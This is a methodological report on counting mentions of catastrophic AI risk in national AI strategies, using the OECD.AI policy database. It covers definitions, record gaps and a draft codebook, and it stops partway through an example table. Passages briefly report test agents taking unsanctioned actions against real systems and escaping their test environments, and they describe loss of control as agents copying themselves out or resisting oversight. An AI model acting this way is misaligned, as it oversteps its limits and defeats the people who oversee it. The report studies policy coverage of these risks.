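# How much national AI strategies say about catastrophic risk: measuring it with the OECD's policy database

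## National AI strategies, the OECD observatory and the question being measured

A national AI strategy is an official document setting out a government's aims and priorities for artificial intelligence across the country. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body with 38 member countries, collects these strategies in a public database, alongside AI laws, funding programmes and other policy records. Researchers can use the database to count how many governments mention the gravest dangers of AI, such as an AI-assisted biological attack or a system that people can no longer shut down. Nobody appears to have published such a count for the whole collection. Smaller studies cover parts of it, and their results depend heavily on what the researchers count as a strategy, a risk and a mention.

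### What a national AI strategy is

Most histories of national AI strategies start with Canada, whose government announced the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy in March 2017. *Building an AI World* (Dutton, 2018), a report for the research institute that led the programme, described it as the first fully funded strategy of its kind. It was mainly a plan for research. The Government of Canada's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* page records C$125 million for the first phase, which paid for research chairs and for institutes in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto. The Commonwealth's *Pan Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* summary lists four objectives, none of which concerns preventing harm: more researchers and skilled graduates, connected centres of excellence, global thought leadership and a national research community.

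China and Finland published strategies in the same year, and many governments followed. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, searched for strategies across 205 UN member and non-member states. They counted 49 countries with a published strategy by the end of 2020, 68 by the end of 2022 and 95 by the end of 2025, with another 30 in preparation. Pelissari, Suyama and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, write that a typical strategy first assesses the country's strengths and weaknesses in AI, then sets out plans under headings such as research, education, digital infrastructure, ethics and regulation, and security and defence. They add that most of these plans are aspirational, with no roadmap and no means of tracking progress.

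A strategy therefore differs from a law, which creates duties and rights. In Canada's newest strategy, *AI for All*, ministers promise to introduce online safety laws and modernise consumer privacy legislation (Government of Canada, *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, 2026), but these promises do not bind companies until Parliament passes the bills. *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) presents the strategy as the start of five years of new legislation, investments and programmes.

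Ministers can name a sum in a strategy, but the legislature still has to grant the money. Canada's ministers did this with C$50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government body that studies and tests for AI risks. Canada's 2017 strategy, for example, got its money through that year's federal budget.

Anyone counting national AI strategies must also decide whether a security strategy counts as one. Faveri and Bhasin exclude the AI strategy of Canada's defence department because they include only documents that are strictly about AI and cover the entire country. The same rule excludes Canada's AI strategy for its federal public service and any general digital strategy with a chapter on AI. Documents called "action plans" or "policy frameworks" count if they meet both criteria. Faveri and Bhasin note that the OECD defines a national AI strategy differently, so two careful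 researchers can start with different lists of documents.

### The OECD, its AI Principles and its database

Governments use the OECD, founded in 1961, to compare policies and agree on common standards. On 22 May 2019 its council adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), usually called the OECD AI Principles. The OECD's 36 members at the time and six other countries signed up, as AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reported, and the OECD now counts 47 adherents. The text contains five principles for trustworthy AI, including transparency, accountability, and a single principle covering robustness, security and safety. It also makes five recommendations to governments, such as investing in research and preparing for changes in the labour market. It is not legally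 binding, but adherents make a political commitment to do their best to follow it.

The Principles contain little about catastrophe. The risks they name for developers and users of AI to manage concern harmful bias, human rights (including safety, security and privacy), labour rights and intellectual property. In a May 2024 revision, adherents agreed that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission an AI system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. This is the closest the Principles come to addressing loss of control. The clause would cover a highly capable system that resists shutdown, but it would equally cover a faulty warehouse robot, so a government that copies it into its strategy has not clearly addressed catastrophic risk.

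The OECD opened an online AI Policy Observatory, OECD.AI, on 27 February 2020, according to its *A platform to share and shape AI policies*, to help governments put the Principles into practice. The observatory included a live database of AI strategies and policies that countries could share and update. In July 2025 the OECD replaced that database with a larger one, now called the OECD.AI Policy Navigator, which had more than 1,300 records at launch. Each record is a "policy initiative", and a national AI strategy is only one kind.

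### Catastrophic risk and the terms around it

Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths or the lasting loss of human control over AI systems. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives a rough threshold of several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order. A pandemic engineered with the help of AI could reach that threshold, unlike a fatal crash involving one driverless car. Existential risk, a threat to humanity's long-term potential, is the most extreme kind of catastrophic risk.

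Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause mass harm, for example with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons or with large cyberattacks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit in the United Kingdom, reports that several companies tested new models in 2025 and could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. The companies released the models with additional safeguards. Fraud with a cloned voice is also deliberate misuse, but the harm it causes is far too small to count as catastrophic.

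Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably correct, interrupt or shut down an AI system. For example, an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks on its own) could copy itself to outside servers and keep running after its operators try to stop it. Definitions differ on how final the loss has to be. Bengio and colleagues use the term only for systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition that includes systems that resist or get around human oversight, or that repeatedly improve themselves.

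Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed the competing definitions of loss of control, found no consensus, and proposed a scale instead. The lowest level, "deviation", causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can stop it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the example.

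Recent incidents show why the choice of definition matters for a count. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two leading developers each described agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs. These events seem to belong near the bottom of the scale. If a government discusses such events in its next strategy, the passage will count as a mention of loss of control under a broad definition but may not under a narrow one.

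Frontier safety is work to find and reduce severe dangers from general-purpose AI models at or near the state of the art. California's legislature, for example, defined frontier models as those whose training takes more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Frontier safety work includes writing frontier AI safety frameworks, in which companies describe how they plan to manage risks as their models grow more capable. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Because frontier safety is an activity, while the other three terms describe dangers, a government can announce money for an AI safety institute without naming any catastrophe that the institute is meant to prevent.

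Governments usually name other kinds of harm in their strategies. In the opening message of *AI for All*, Canada's AI minister lists job security, privacy, sustainability, sovereignty and trust. The chapter on protecting Canadians adds biased algorithms, deepfakes and election misinformation. One action in that chapter comes closer to frontier safety. The government will work with frontier AI companies to protect people and critical systems from "cyber and national security threats from advanced AI systems", though the passage does not specify how large those threats might be. Elsewhere in the strategy, the government reports that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity, but it cites the figure as evidence of the low public trust that holds back adoption. A software search for that phrase would still count it as a match.

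The two groups of harms differ in scale and in the evidence available. Researchers can examine a hiring tool for bias today, but for catastrophic risks they rely more on laboratory tests and on reasoning about future systems. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, judged that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities for loss of control as they define it. Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé argue in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (2026), a post on the OECD's blog, that governments often cannot estimate the likelihood or severity of emerging AI risks with confidence but must make policy anyway.

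The point at which a government could intervene also differs. Bias in lending or a breach of health records usually comes to light in a particular application, where a sector regulator may already have powers. Schwab and colleagues explain that dangerous capabilities arise when a developer trains a model, and that every product built on the model inherits them. An inspector looking at a single product may not see them. A strategy can therefore cover bias, privacy and jobs thoroughly without addressing these capabilities at all. General words such as "safe" or "trustworthy" don't show which kind of risk a strategy means, since governments use them for both.

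### Why people count mentions, and what the basic measure is

The count of policy texts is meant to show whether governments neglect catastrophic risks compared with their other aims for AI. The legal article *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that existing regulatory initiatives deal piecemeal with problems such as privacy, discrimination and consumer safety, and leave aside AI as an existential threat. The count tests part of that claim. It also gives later researchers a baseline for seeing whether attention rises after an international summit or a serious incident.

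The number of strategies that mention catastrophic risk means little without similar counts for other topics. Faveri and Bhasin found support for national AI research in 71 of the 74 strategies they read, and national security as a goal in 15. If ten strategies in a similar set mentioned catastrophic risk, it would be rare compared with research but not much rarer than national security.

A very low figure would not prove neglect, because neglect implies that a government should be paying more attention than it is. Most countries have no company that builds frontier models. Schwab and colleagues set out, and then test, the policy analyst Anton Leicht's argument that such countries can achieve more by governing how people deploy AI than by trying to constrain its developers. They also observe that getting a fair share of AI's benefits is the more pressing concern for many governments. But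 a pandemic or an uncontrolled AI system would not stay in the country where a developer trained the model. Readers who give more weight to that point will find a low figure more troubling.

The basic measure is the mention rate, which is the share of national AI strategies in a chosen set that contain at least one passage on catastrophic risk. A researcher reads each strategy for such passages and can calculate the rate by strategy or by country, so that a government with three successive strategies counts once. Either way, one vague sentence counts as much as a full chapter on a funded programme. Depth of coverage, meaning how far a text goes beyond naming a risk, needs a separate measure.

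The main difficulty is that a government may leave a risk out of its strategy and deal with it somewhere else. Faveri and Bhasin suspect this explains their low figure for national security, since many states write separate security strategies that involve AI. Safety institutes raise the same problem. Canada's government lists its AI Safety Institute as an initiative separate from the 2017 strategy, so a researcher who read only that strategy would miss it. The Public Policy Forum's *Six key takeaways from Canada's AI strategy* reports that Germany announced a national AI Security Institute in direct response to cyber risk from frontier models. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda rather than a national strategy, has a section on assessing the risk of loss of control.

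Searching every policy initiative in the OECD database, not only the strategies, would recover some of this material, but not what governments keep secret. Schwab and colleagues excluded defence and national security from their study because states often do not publish their rules in these areas, and an outsider cannot tell an unpublished rule from one that does not exist.

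## What the OECD database contains and how entries get into it

A search of the OECD's database can find only what governments and OECD staff have entered. Most of the records describe something other than a national AI strategy, and many are short forms with a link to a document on another website. Anyone counting mentions of catastrophic risk therefore needs to know how the records got into the database and how much text they contain.

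### How the database grew

The OECD ran the earlier version of the database jointly with the European Commission. Susan Ariel Aaronson went through it record by record for *Building Trust in AI* (2023), a paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. In August 2022 Aaronson found 814 initiatives from 61 countries and the European Union. In March 2025 the front page, *National AI policies & strategies* (2021), gave a total of over 1,000, from 69 countries, territories and the EU. At the July 2025 relaunch the total was over 1,300, from more than 80 jurisdictions and international organisations. *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit*, the design documentation for a tool the OECD released in 2026, gives 2,297 initiatives and 1,091 documents.

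The total rose by about 1,000, or roughly three-quarters, after the relaunch, while the OECD still described its coverage as more than 80 jurisdictions. Most of the additional records must be laws, programmes, advisory bodies and the like, because Faveri and Bhasin had only 74 national strategies in their final dataset, even counting updated versions separately. Some of the additional records may be years old.

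Better collection explains part of the increase. Before the Toolkit's first release, OECD staff searched for missing initiatives and uploaded them, so that each policy area would have examples from several regions. At the relaunch, the OECD also planned a simpler submission form and the import of initiatives from a separate project on the EU's coordinated AI plan. All of these steps can add entries without a government adopting anything new. The published totals don't separate new policies from newly entered ones, so the rise from 1,300 to 2,297 isn't evidence of an equal rise in policymaking.

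A researcher could estimate the split by comparing each initiative's start year with its record's "added on" date, but this works poorly for older material. Two records of the OECD's own projects have start years of 2019 and 2023, yet both have an "added on" date of 9 July 2025. According to the blog dates on its *AI Risk & Accountability* page, the OECD announced the relaunch one day later, so 9 July probably marks the transfer to the new system. The comparison should work better for records added since then. For trends in catastrophic-risk mentions, the date on the strategy itself is safer, because a 2019 strategy uploaded in 2026 would otherwise count as evidence about 2026.

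### One record, field by field

The database has a record about itself, *Global AI Initiatives Navigator (GAIIN)* (2025), under the name the OECD used at the relaunch. According to its first lines, a national contact point added the record in July 2025 and an OECD analyst last updated it on 25 December 2025. The record then gives a short description and the initiative's name in its original language.

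The next field, "initiative overview", is for a fuller summary. In this record it contains only "To be determined", more than five months after the record was posted. A search of the overviews would find nothing in this record, whatever the initiative itself contained.

The remaining fields are mostly labels. The category is "AI Policy Frameworks and Initiatives (intergovernmental or supranational)". The initiative type, "Other AI Policy Frameworks and Initiatives", adds almost nothing to that. The status is active, the start year is 2019 and the initiative is non-binding. The last field links to other web pages. Some records, such as *OECD AI Policy Observatory (OECD.AI)*, also have a field for the OECD AI Principles.

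Category and initiative type are the most useful fields for a count, because a researcher can use them to find likely national strategies before reading any documents. Status needs more care, because it goes out of date if nobody updates the record. In July 2025, the *OECD AI Index* (2025), a set of country indicators, was listed as "proposed or under development", and the OECD published it seven months later. The fields for participating organisations and countries in the same record were empty.

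The "binding" field applies to the whole initiative, so it does not measure how deeply the initiative covers a particular risk. For example, if a parliament passed a law on hiring software and mentioned in the preamble that advanced AI might one day escape human control, the database would correctly list the law as "binding", even though it contained no binding measure on loss of control.

None of the fields in these records shows which dangers an initiative addresses. The principles field comes closest, since it could link a strategy to the OECD's broad principle on robustness, security and safety. Two strategies could have the same labels even if one has a chapter on engineered pandemics and the other never discusses them.

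### Who submits entries and who checks them

National contact points, who represent their governments in dealings with the OECD on AI policy, voluntarily submit most of the material. OECD analysts also add records. Under the current system, a government's submission appears on the site immediately, and analysts and contact points review it afterwards. The contact points go through their country's data twice a year. On the front page of *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator* (2025), the OECD asks readers to write in about policies it has not listed.

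The OECD presents submissions as factual descriptions of what countries have done, and does not vet them for effectiveness or endorse them. These descriptions can be inaccurate. Governments claimed to have evaluated 48 of their initiatives, but Aaronson found only four evaluations and three that seemed to be in progress. Of the other initiatives, 27 had no link to an evaluation, eight linked to reports of another kind, and the rest linked to error pages, government sites without the evaluation, or a Japanese document that Aaronson could not translate effectively.

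A record about frontier safety would go through the same process. If a ministry submitted a programme to test advanced models for dangerous capabilities, the record would look the same whether the programme had twenty staff or none. The database is therefore better evidence of what governments say they are doing than of what they do. This matters less for a mention rate, which measures what governments write, than for a measure of depth.

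Voluntary submission also makes coverage uneven. OECD staff told Aaronson that contact points may lack complete or current information from all the agencies working on AI, and that some report everything while others report less. Aaronson observed that most of the countries that reported the most were leading producers of AI research and services, with Colombia and Turkey as exceptions. A country may have many records because its government is active or merely because its contact point is diligent. Frontier safety work seems especially easy to miss, because it is often done by a security agency or a specialist institute rather than the ministry that deals with the OECD.

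### Blank, duplicate and missing material

Of the 814 records in 2022, about 30 were blank and four were duplicates, which left 780. CIGI's tables and notes list the duplicates. Argentina's national AI plan appeared twice with the same title and description, as did a German research programme, and two Australian initiatives each appeared under two different titles. Poland had two records for a policy with the same name but different start dates, 2020 and 2021, and Aaronson kept both. Some records had little to do with AI policy as people now understand it. Italy had listed a supercomputing centre with a start date of 1969, and Aaronson found no connection to AI in Simplex, a Portuguese programme to simplify administrative procedures.

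These figures describe the old database, and the OECD may have cleaned up many of the records at the relaunch. Even if it did not, duplicates would barely affect a mention rate, since four records in 814 is about 0.5%. Blank records, at about 4%, would matter a little more.

Missing text is a much larger problem. The best figures come from a sister database, the STIP Compass, in which the European Commission and the OECD collect science, technology and innovation policies in a similar way. In *From Policy Documents to Structured Survey Responses*, Cole, Deschryvere and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could fill in the survey from the web pages that officials in six countries had linked to their initiatives. They first had to discard every initiative with no link or with fewer than about 100 words of linked text. That removed 25% of the initiatives in Germany, 27% in Korea,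 30% in Canada, 31% in Spain, 32% in Finland and 47% in Türkiye.

If the AI database has similar gaps, they would distort comparisons between countries. In an invented example, one in five initiatives in both Germany and Türkiye discusses catastrophic risk. A search that counted initiatives with missing text as not discussing it would find 15% in Germany and less than 11% in Türkiye. Researchers can avoid this error by excluding initiatives they cannot read from the total when they calculate each percentage.

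The Navigator's own totals suggest a similar gap. It has 1,091 documents for 2,297 initiatives, so unless many records share a document, more than half have none. Some records without a document link to a web page that contains the full text. Others describe an advisory body or a grant scheme, which may never have had a policy document.

Users of the relaunched database still have to correct it by hand. Oxera (2026), an economics consultancy, downloaded the records for the European Economic Area and the UK in May 2026 to build a map of AI laws and guidance. It added four missing policies (two from the UK and one each from Portugal and the EU), replaced some titles and links with more authoritative ones, and removed six policies that had expired in 2025. It also found that the OECD collects the EU's own policies without classifying them, so filtering by policy type would exclude all of them.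 Faveri and Bhasin also give outdated entries as one reason for building their own list of strategies instead of relying on existing compilations such as the OECD's.

### Whether the OECD's categories capture frontier safety

If the OECD already sorted policies by the dangers they address, a count would be easy. The most detailed set of categories is in its AI Policy Toolkit, a site where officials fill in a questionnaire about their country's policies, identify gaps and look up what other governments have done. The examples come from the Navigator. The questionnaire has six sections, or pillars, which the OECD modelled on the way governments tend to organise their strategies:

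- Governance and institutions: the national strategy, dedicated bodies and their mandates, oversight mechanisms, international engagement.
- Research, investment and commercialisation: public research funding, support for start-ups, private investment, technology transfer, exports.
- Energy, connectivity and compute: computing capacity, power supply, broadband, environmental standards.
- Data governance: open data, interoperability, cross-border data flows, datasets in local languages.
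- Adoption and use: help for small firms, guidance on responsible deployment, public sector use, transparency and accountability requirements.
- Human capital and education: AI literacy, school curricula, retraining, talent, monitoring of the labour market.

None of the pillars, or the areas listed under them, is about frontier safety, loss of control or catastrophic misuse. "Oversight mechanisms" comes closest, but a regulator that audits lending software would satisfy it. Each pillar contains policy options, which are single government actions such as setting up a regulator. The OECD's example options cover things like research centres, data sharing between ministries, access to cloud services and shared computing infrastructure. One of them, research on the legal and societal aspects of AI, could include work on catastrophic risk but doesn't require it.

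The way the OECD built the questionnaire may help to keep the subject out. The OECD drew the options from its own analysis, from what governments had already submitted to the Navigator, and from interviews and workshops with officials. The workshops took place in Southeast Asia, Latin America and Africa, and the African participants in particular wanted practical guidance that a government with little technical capacity could use. The OECD leaves a priority out of the questionnaire if its collection has no relevant material on it. A subject that few governments write about could therefore be missing from the questionnaire, which might otherwise prompt them to write about it. The OECD publishes a list of the omitted priorities with each release. If frontier safety were on that list, it would mean the OECD had looked for examples and found none.

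The Toolkit's search system could find documents that address frontier safety if OECD staff wrote a definition of it, but the results would not give a mention rate. For each policy priority, staff write a short neutral definition, and software retrieves documents with passages close to it in meaning. Three language models then judge each document. The system shows a document to users if at least two models confidently accept it, and OECD analysts review the uncertain cases. The models accept a document only if it addresses the priority in substance, so they would reject a strategy with one sentence on loss of control. The system also shows at most ten examples worldwide for each priority, however many documents qualify. The OECD has not yet calibrated the models against a fixed set of human decisions.

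Users can ask questions about one document at a time, which is more promising for a careful reader with a list of strategies. The system still rejects questions about topics on a blocklist of harmful subjects, so it might reject one about how a strategy covers biological weapons. The OECD tests how often the system wrongly rejects legitimate questions.

The OECD.AI Index is another possible source. *The OECD.AI Index (technical paper)* (OECD, 2026), published on 19 February, describes it in the foreword as a composite of 28 indicators that track how far countries have carried out the 2019 Recommendation on AI. The indicators fall under five components, one for each of the Recommendation's requests to governments: investing in research, fostering an inclusive ecosystem for AI, shaping governance and the policy environment, building human capacity, and international co-operation. The Index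 has no component for robustness, security and safety because that principle belongs to the other half of the Recommendation.

An indicator on safety institutes, for example, could still fit under governance or international co-operation. Researchers should check all 28 indicators in the technical paper before using the Index as a proxy for frontier safety or ruling it out. It would be a limited proxy at best. The OECD explains on its *OECD.AI Index* page that the Index covers only member countries and should not be treated as a ranking. The published results are for 2023 and 2024, according to a summary by НРАТ, Ukraine's repository of academic texts, so they predate several of the developments that have since drawn governments' attention to advanced AI. The summary also describes the Index as modular, so the OECD could add a frontier safety indicator later if it had comparable data.

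### The OECD's other work on advanced AI

Although the database has no such category, the OECD has separate projects on severe AI risks. Its *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* maps four scenarios for the technology, and the work fed into the International AI Safety Report 2026. An OECD.AI contributor's *Projects* page lists an expert panel on thresholds for frontier AI risks, which the OECD organised with the UK AI Safety Institute, and a public consultation on the same subject. A threshold here is a level of risk or capability at which a developer or government should take a further step, such as adding safeguards or halting a release.

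The OECD also runs the Hiroshima reporting framework, which grew out of a G7 process and launched in February 2025. Developers of advanced AI use it to report voluntarily on how they manage risks, and the OECD has begun to analyse the second version of these reports in *Inside AI risk management*. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor tracks harmful events and near misses. These sources are closer to catastrophic risk than anything in the Toolkit's pillars, but they cover companies and incidents, so they don't show whether the government of Chile or Kenya, for example, has written about loss of control in its strategy.

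In their December 2026 post on the OECD's blog, Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé discuss recent cases of AI agents escaping their test environments. They recommend that governments rely less on predicting particular harms and more on resilience, by reducing society's vulnerabilities and limiting how far any harm can spread. A government that followed this advice might write at length about emergency planning and backup systems without mentioning uncontrolled AI systems. Coders applying a strict codebook (the written rules for deciding which passages count) would then record that its strategy doesn't address catastrophic risk.

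### What labels can answer and what needs the full text

A researcher can use the labels to find how many initiatives each government has submitted, how many are binding, when they started and which are probably national strategies. The resulting list of strategies is a useful starting point, but it needs checking by hand for duplicates, expired versions and missing countries.

Searching titles for "AI safety institute" or "AI security institute" would find some of the governments that have set one up, but the count would be only a minimum, and possibly a very low one. In Aaronson's figures for 2022, only 41 initiatives had "trust", "responsible", "inclusive" or "ethical" in their titles, while the OECD placed 170 under its theme of values-based principles for trustworthy AI. A title search for those words would have found at most a quarter of that group. It would have missed Canada's Directive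 on Automated Decision-Making, which sets rules for how federal departments use such systems.

Overviews contain more detail than titles, but their writers have already chosen what to leave out. Cole and colleagues compared officials' statements of an initiative's objectives with a language model's statements from the linked text and found no overlap in about 36% of cases. Officials tended to write briefly about broad aims, while the model gave more procedural detail, so neither was necessarily wrong. In Canada's *AI for All*, the promise to work with frontier companies on threats from advanced AI is a single action in one chapter, and an accurate two-sentence summary of the strategy could easily omit it. A mention of catastrophic risk in an overview is a good reason to open the document, but the lack of one is very weak evidence that the document doesn't cover it.

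The mention rate therefore has to come from the full texts, as does any judgement about depth of coverage or which catastrophe a government has in mind. This takes more work than downloading the records, because many documents are on government websites, where links break, and many are in languages the researcher may not read. The cost of software is no longer much of an obstacle. Cole and colleagues spent €447 on the language model for their whole six-country study, or about half a euro for each of the 845 usable initiatives it ended with. Researchers who would rather start from documents already gathered can use AGORA, a collection at Georgetown University, though most of its texts are from the United States.

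## How the share is calculated

The mention rate comes from a single division:

mention rate = documents with a qualifying passage ÷ documents examined

Before calculating the share, a researcher using the OECD's records must decide which records are national AI strategies, which document represents each country, what text to read and which passages qualify. Some of these choices change the result by a few percentage points, and others can double it. The worked examples below use invented counts, some of them set against real totals. In the main example, a researcher examines one strategy from each of 70 countries and finds a qualifying passage in 12, a mention rate of 17%.

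### Selecting the strategies

Filtering the OECD's records by category and initiative type is the quickest way to get a first list, but the types need checking. When Aaronson sorted the older database for *Initiatives by 62 Governments According to the OECD.AI Website*, some of the OECD's terms lacked clear definitions, so Aaronson and a research assistant built their own typology. Many initiatives still fitted two or more of the new types. Strategies were the largest group, but a strategy in that typology may cover only one ministry or industry.

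A loose filter usually lowers the mention rate because it lets in documents, such as a plan for AI in farming, that count toward the total but are unlikely to discuss engineered pandemics. The exception is a filter that lets in defence or cybersecurity strategies, whose writers have more reason to discuss weapons and large attacks.

The share also depends on which record statuses are included. Keeping only "active" records suits a count of current policy, but it removes the superseded strategies that a study of trends would need. Including drafts is riskier because it can credit a country with a policy it never adopted. Schwab and colleagues report, for example, that South Africa's government withdrew its Draft National AI Policy in April 2026.

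Schwab and colleagues started with the Navigator and UNESCO's country profiles, then searched official gazettes, statute databases and ministry websites. They used the same search terms for every jurisdiction, whether or not they expected to find anything. Doing the same would also help a count of catastrophic-risk mentions. A researcher who searches British documents harder because they expect the British government to write about loss of control will tend to confirm that expectation.

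The list of strategies should be final, with an exact count, before anyone starts reading them. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025), which used OECD data, described its sample as "15-20 national AI strategies". Three qualifying strategies would be 20% of 15 but 15% of 20. The number of countries is also uncertain. Arab News' *AI's shadow global governance* puts it at more than 70, while Faveri and Bhasin counted 95 by the end of 2025. The 12 countries in the main example are 17% of 70, but the share would fall to 13% if the total were 95 and none of the 25 additional countries had a qualifying passage.

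### Choosing one document for each country

Many governments have published an original strategy, an update and one or more action plans. A researcher can use the most recent document, the best-known one, or all of them.

*How countries write their AI futures*, by Antoine and Chalmers, uses the most recent strategy for each of 56 countries on x.Machina, a policy-mapping platform the two co-founded. It notes that the position of the United States depends on which document represents the country. For a count of current policy, the most recent adopted strategy is the best default, provided it covers the whole country and sets out general aims. Otherwise, a short set of proposals for legislators could displace a full strategy just because it came out later.

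A country qualifies if any of its documents contains a qualifying passage, so checking more documents per country can raise the share that qualifies but never lower it. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, analysed 213 documents from 54 countries, or about four per country, including reports from ministries and commissions as well as national plans. If each document had a 10% chance of containing a qualifying passage, about 10% of countries would qualify with one document each, and about 34% would with four, assuming the chances were independent. The real increase would be smaller because officials in one government read and copy each other's work. The rule also favours governments that publish a lot.

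Poland's two records with the same name show why a person sometimes has to make the choice. According to Aaronson's notes in *Initiatives by 62 Governments According to the OECD.AI Website*, the policy from 2021 has no end date, while the other runs from 2020 to 2030. Software that removes records with matching titles would delete one without comparing the texts, and keeping both could count Poland twice.

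EU member states raise a different problem because they are also covered by AI strategies and laws that EU institutions write. Schwab and colleagues looked for six features in each jurisdiction's definitions of general-purpose AI. France and Germany each had one of the six in their domestic documents, and would have had all six if EU definitions had counted. A mention rate could jump in the same way if one EU text counted for every member state. Crediting each country only with what its own government wrote, and reporting the EU separately, avoids this.

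### Getting the text and the translations

A strategy that the software cannot read looks the same as one that doesn't mention catastrophic risk. The OECD met this problem when it built its Toolkit. *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit* describes software that removes duplicate and corrupt files and converts PDFs to text, and it also lists a vision model for extracting material from PDFs. Scanned pages, text boxes and tables often fail to convert. Because these failures can hide mentions but not create them, poor conversion lowers the share. A simple check is to compare each strategy's word count with its page count. If a 60-page strategy yields only 300 words, it should be converted again.

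Language has a less predictable effect. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, worked with the consultancy PwC on a tool for mapping the topics of AI policies. They took documents from the OECD's repository, and the institute's experts added important ones that were missing. The tool could handle only documents in English, according to *Characterizing AI Policy using Natural Language Processing* (Yelizarova, 2022). A mention rate based on such a sample describes governments that publish in English, which may write more or less about catastrophic risk than others. English versions can also be abridged, and may omit passages on unlikely disasters.

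It is safer to read the original text with a translation beside it. For documents in Arabic, German, Hebrew and Korean, which nobody on their team read well enough, Schwab and colleagues used AI-assisted translation, translated the result back to check it, and asked experts to settle any differences. A second researcher also had to confirm any translation marked as low-confidence. Some ambiguities remain even in a good translation. The German word *Sicherheit* and the Spanish *seguridad* can both mean either "safety" or "security", so a chapter on protecting networks may be translated as a chapter on AI safety.

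At the end of this stage, the researcher should mark each country "examined" or "not examined", and only examined countries can later score "no mention". Schwab and colleagues made a similar distinction between a confirmed absence, found after a completed search, and "coverage uncertain". In the main example, suppose the researcher could read only 60 of the 70 strategies and found the 12 mentions among them. The mention rate among examined strategies would be 20%. The rate for all 70 would be 17% if none of the ten unread strategies had a mention and 31% if all ten did. Publishing the range of 17% to 31% is more honest than choosing one end of it.

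### A codebook for catastrophic risk

The codebook turns the definitions of catastrophic risk into decisions about particular sentences. A usable one needs separate codes, because governments may write about biological weapons without discussing uncontrolled AI:

- **Loss of control:** a system that people cannot correct or shut down, with serious consequences.
- **Catastrophic misuse:** deliberate mass harm, including very large cyberattacks.
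- **Other catastrophic risk:** AI may cause mass deaths or a comparable disaster by some other route, or by a route the text does not specify. "Existential risk" with no further explanation belongs here.
- **Frontier safety:** government plans or support for work on severe dangers from the most capable models.

A passage can have several codes. A strategy counts towards the mention rate if any of its passages is coded for loss of control, catastrophic misuse or other catastrophic risk. The frontier safety code alone is not enough, because a government that pays for an AI safety institute would then count as having discussed a catastrophe even if it never named one. The researcher should report the share for frontier safety separately. Including it in the headline figure would raise that figure, perhaps considerably.

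Depth of coverage needs its own scale. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from April 2026, offers a precedent. Its author scored 21 laws, company policies and other governance documents on a range of AI risks: 0 for no mention, 1 for a mention without practical provisions, 2 for specific provisions, and 3 for provisions backed by enforcement. National strategies seldom contain enforcement powers, so the top of the scale has to change:

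- **0:** no mention.
- **1:** the text names or describes the risk.
- **2:** the text also commits the government to a specific action on that risk, such as testing models or drafting a law.
- **3:** that action has a stated budget or a binding legal duty behind it.

The action must address the coded risk. If ministers describe loss of control on one page and announce funding for school computers on another, the depth for loss of control is 1. Schwab and colleagues similarly distinguish provisions that act on a risk from those merely motivated by it.

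The lowest score that counts as coverage can change the share more than any other rule. In the Forum post, 58% of the combinations of document and risk area scored 0, 30% scored 1, 10% scored 2 and 2% scored 3. Counting scores of 1 or more gives 42%, and counting scores of 2 or more gives 12%. These figures cover many kinds of risk and include company policies, so they don't show how large the gap would be for national strategies. Coders would disagree more often if the scale were finer. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, a newsletter post (learnbydoingwithsteven, 2026), reports that researchers at MIT and Georgetown replaced a five-point scale of coverage with a three-point one because it was more reliable.

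AGORA's codebook is a useful model for the remaining rules. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*, annotators consider 77 codes for each document and usually apply them segment by segment. They tag what the text states or "clearly and directly" implies, judging each segment on its own without following cross-references. Under that rule, a minister's promise to implement the EU AI Act would not count as a mention of loss of control, even though guidance under the Act lists loss of control among the risks developers should assess. A researcher could label such references separately and show how much they would add to the share.

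AGORA's annotators consider only operative text, meaning text with a practical effect, and leave out explanatory preambles. This rule makes sense for laws but would not suit a mention rate, because a strategy may discuss catastrophe only in its foreword or its chapter on future risks. Leaving those pages out would lower the mention rate and partly turn it into a measure of depth. It is simpler to read everything and use the depth scale to distinguish a remark in a foreword from a funded programme.

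### Testing the codebook on borderline passages

Most disagreements between coders are over a few recurring phrases, so the codebook should specify in advance how to code them. The passages in this table are invented.

| Passage | Code | Depth | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We will promote safe and trustworthy AI." | None | 0 | It names no danger. |
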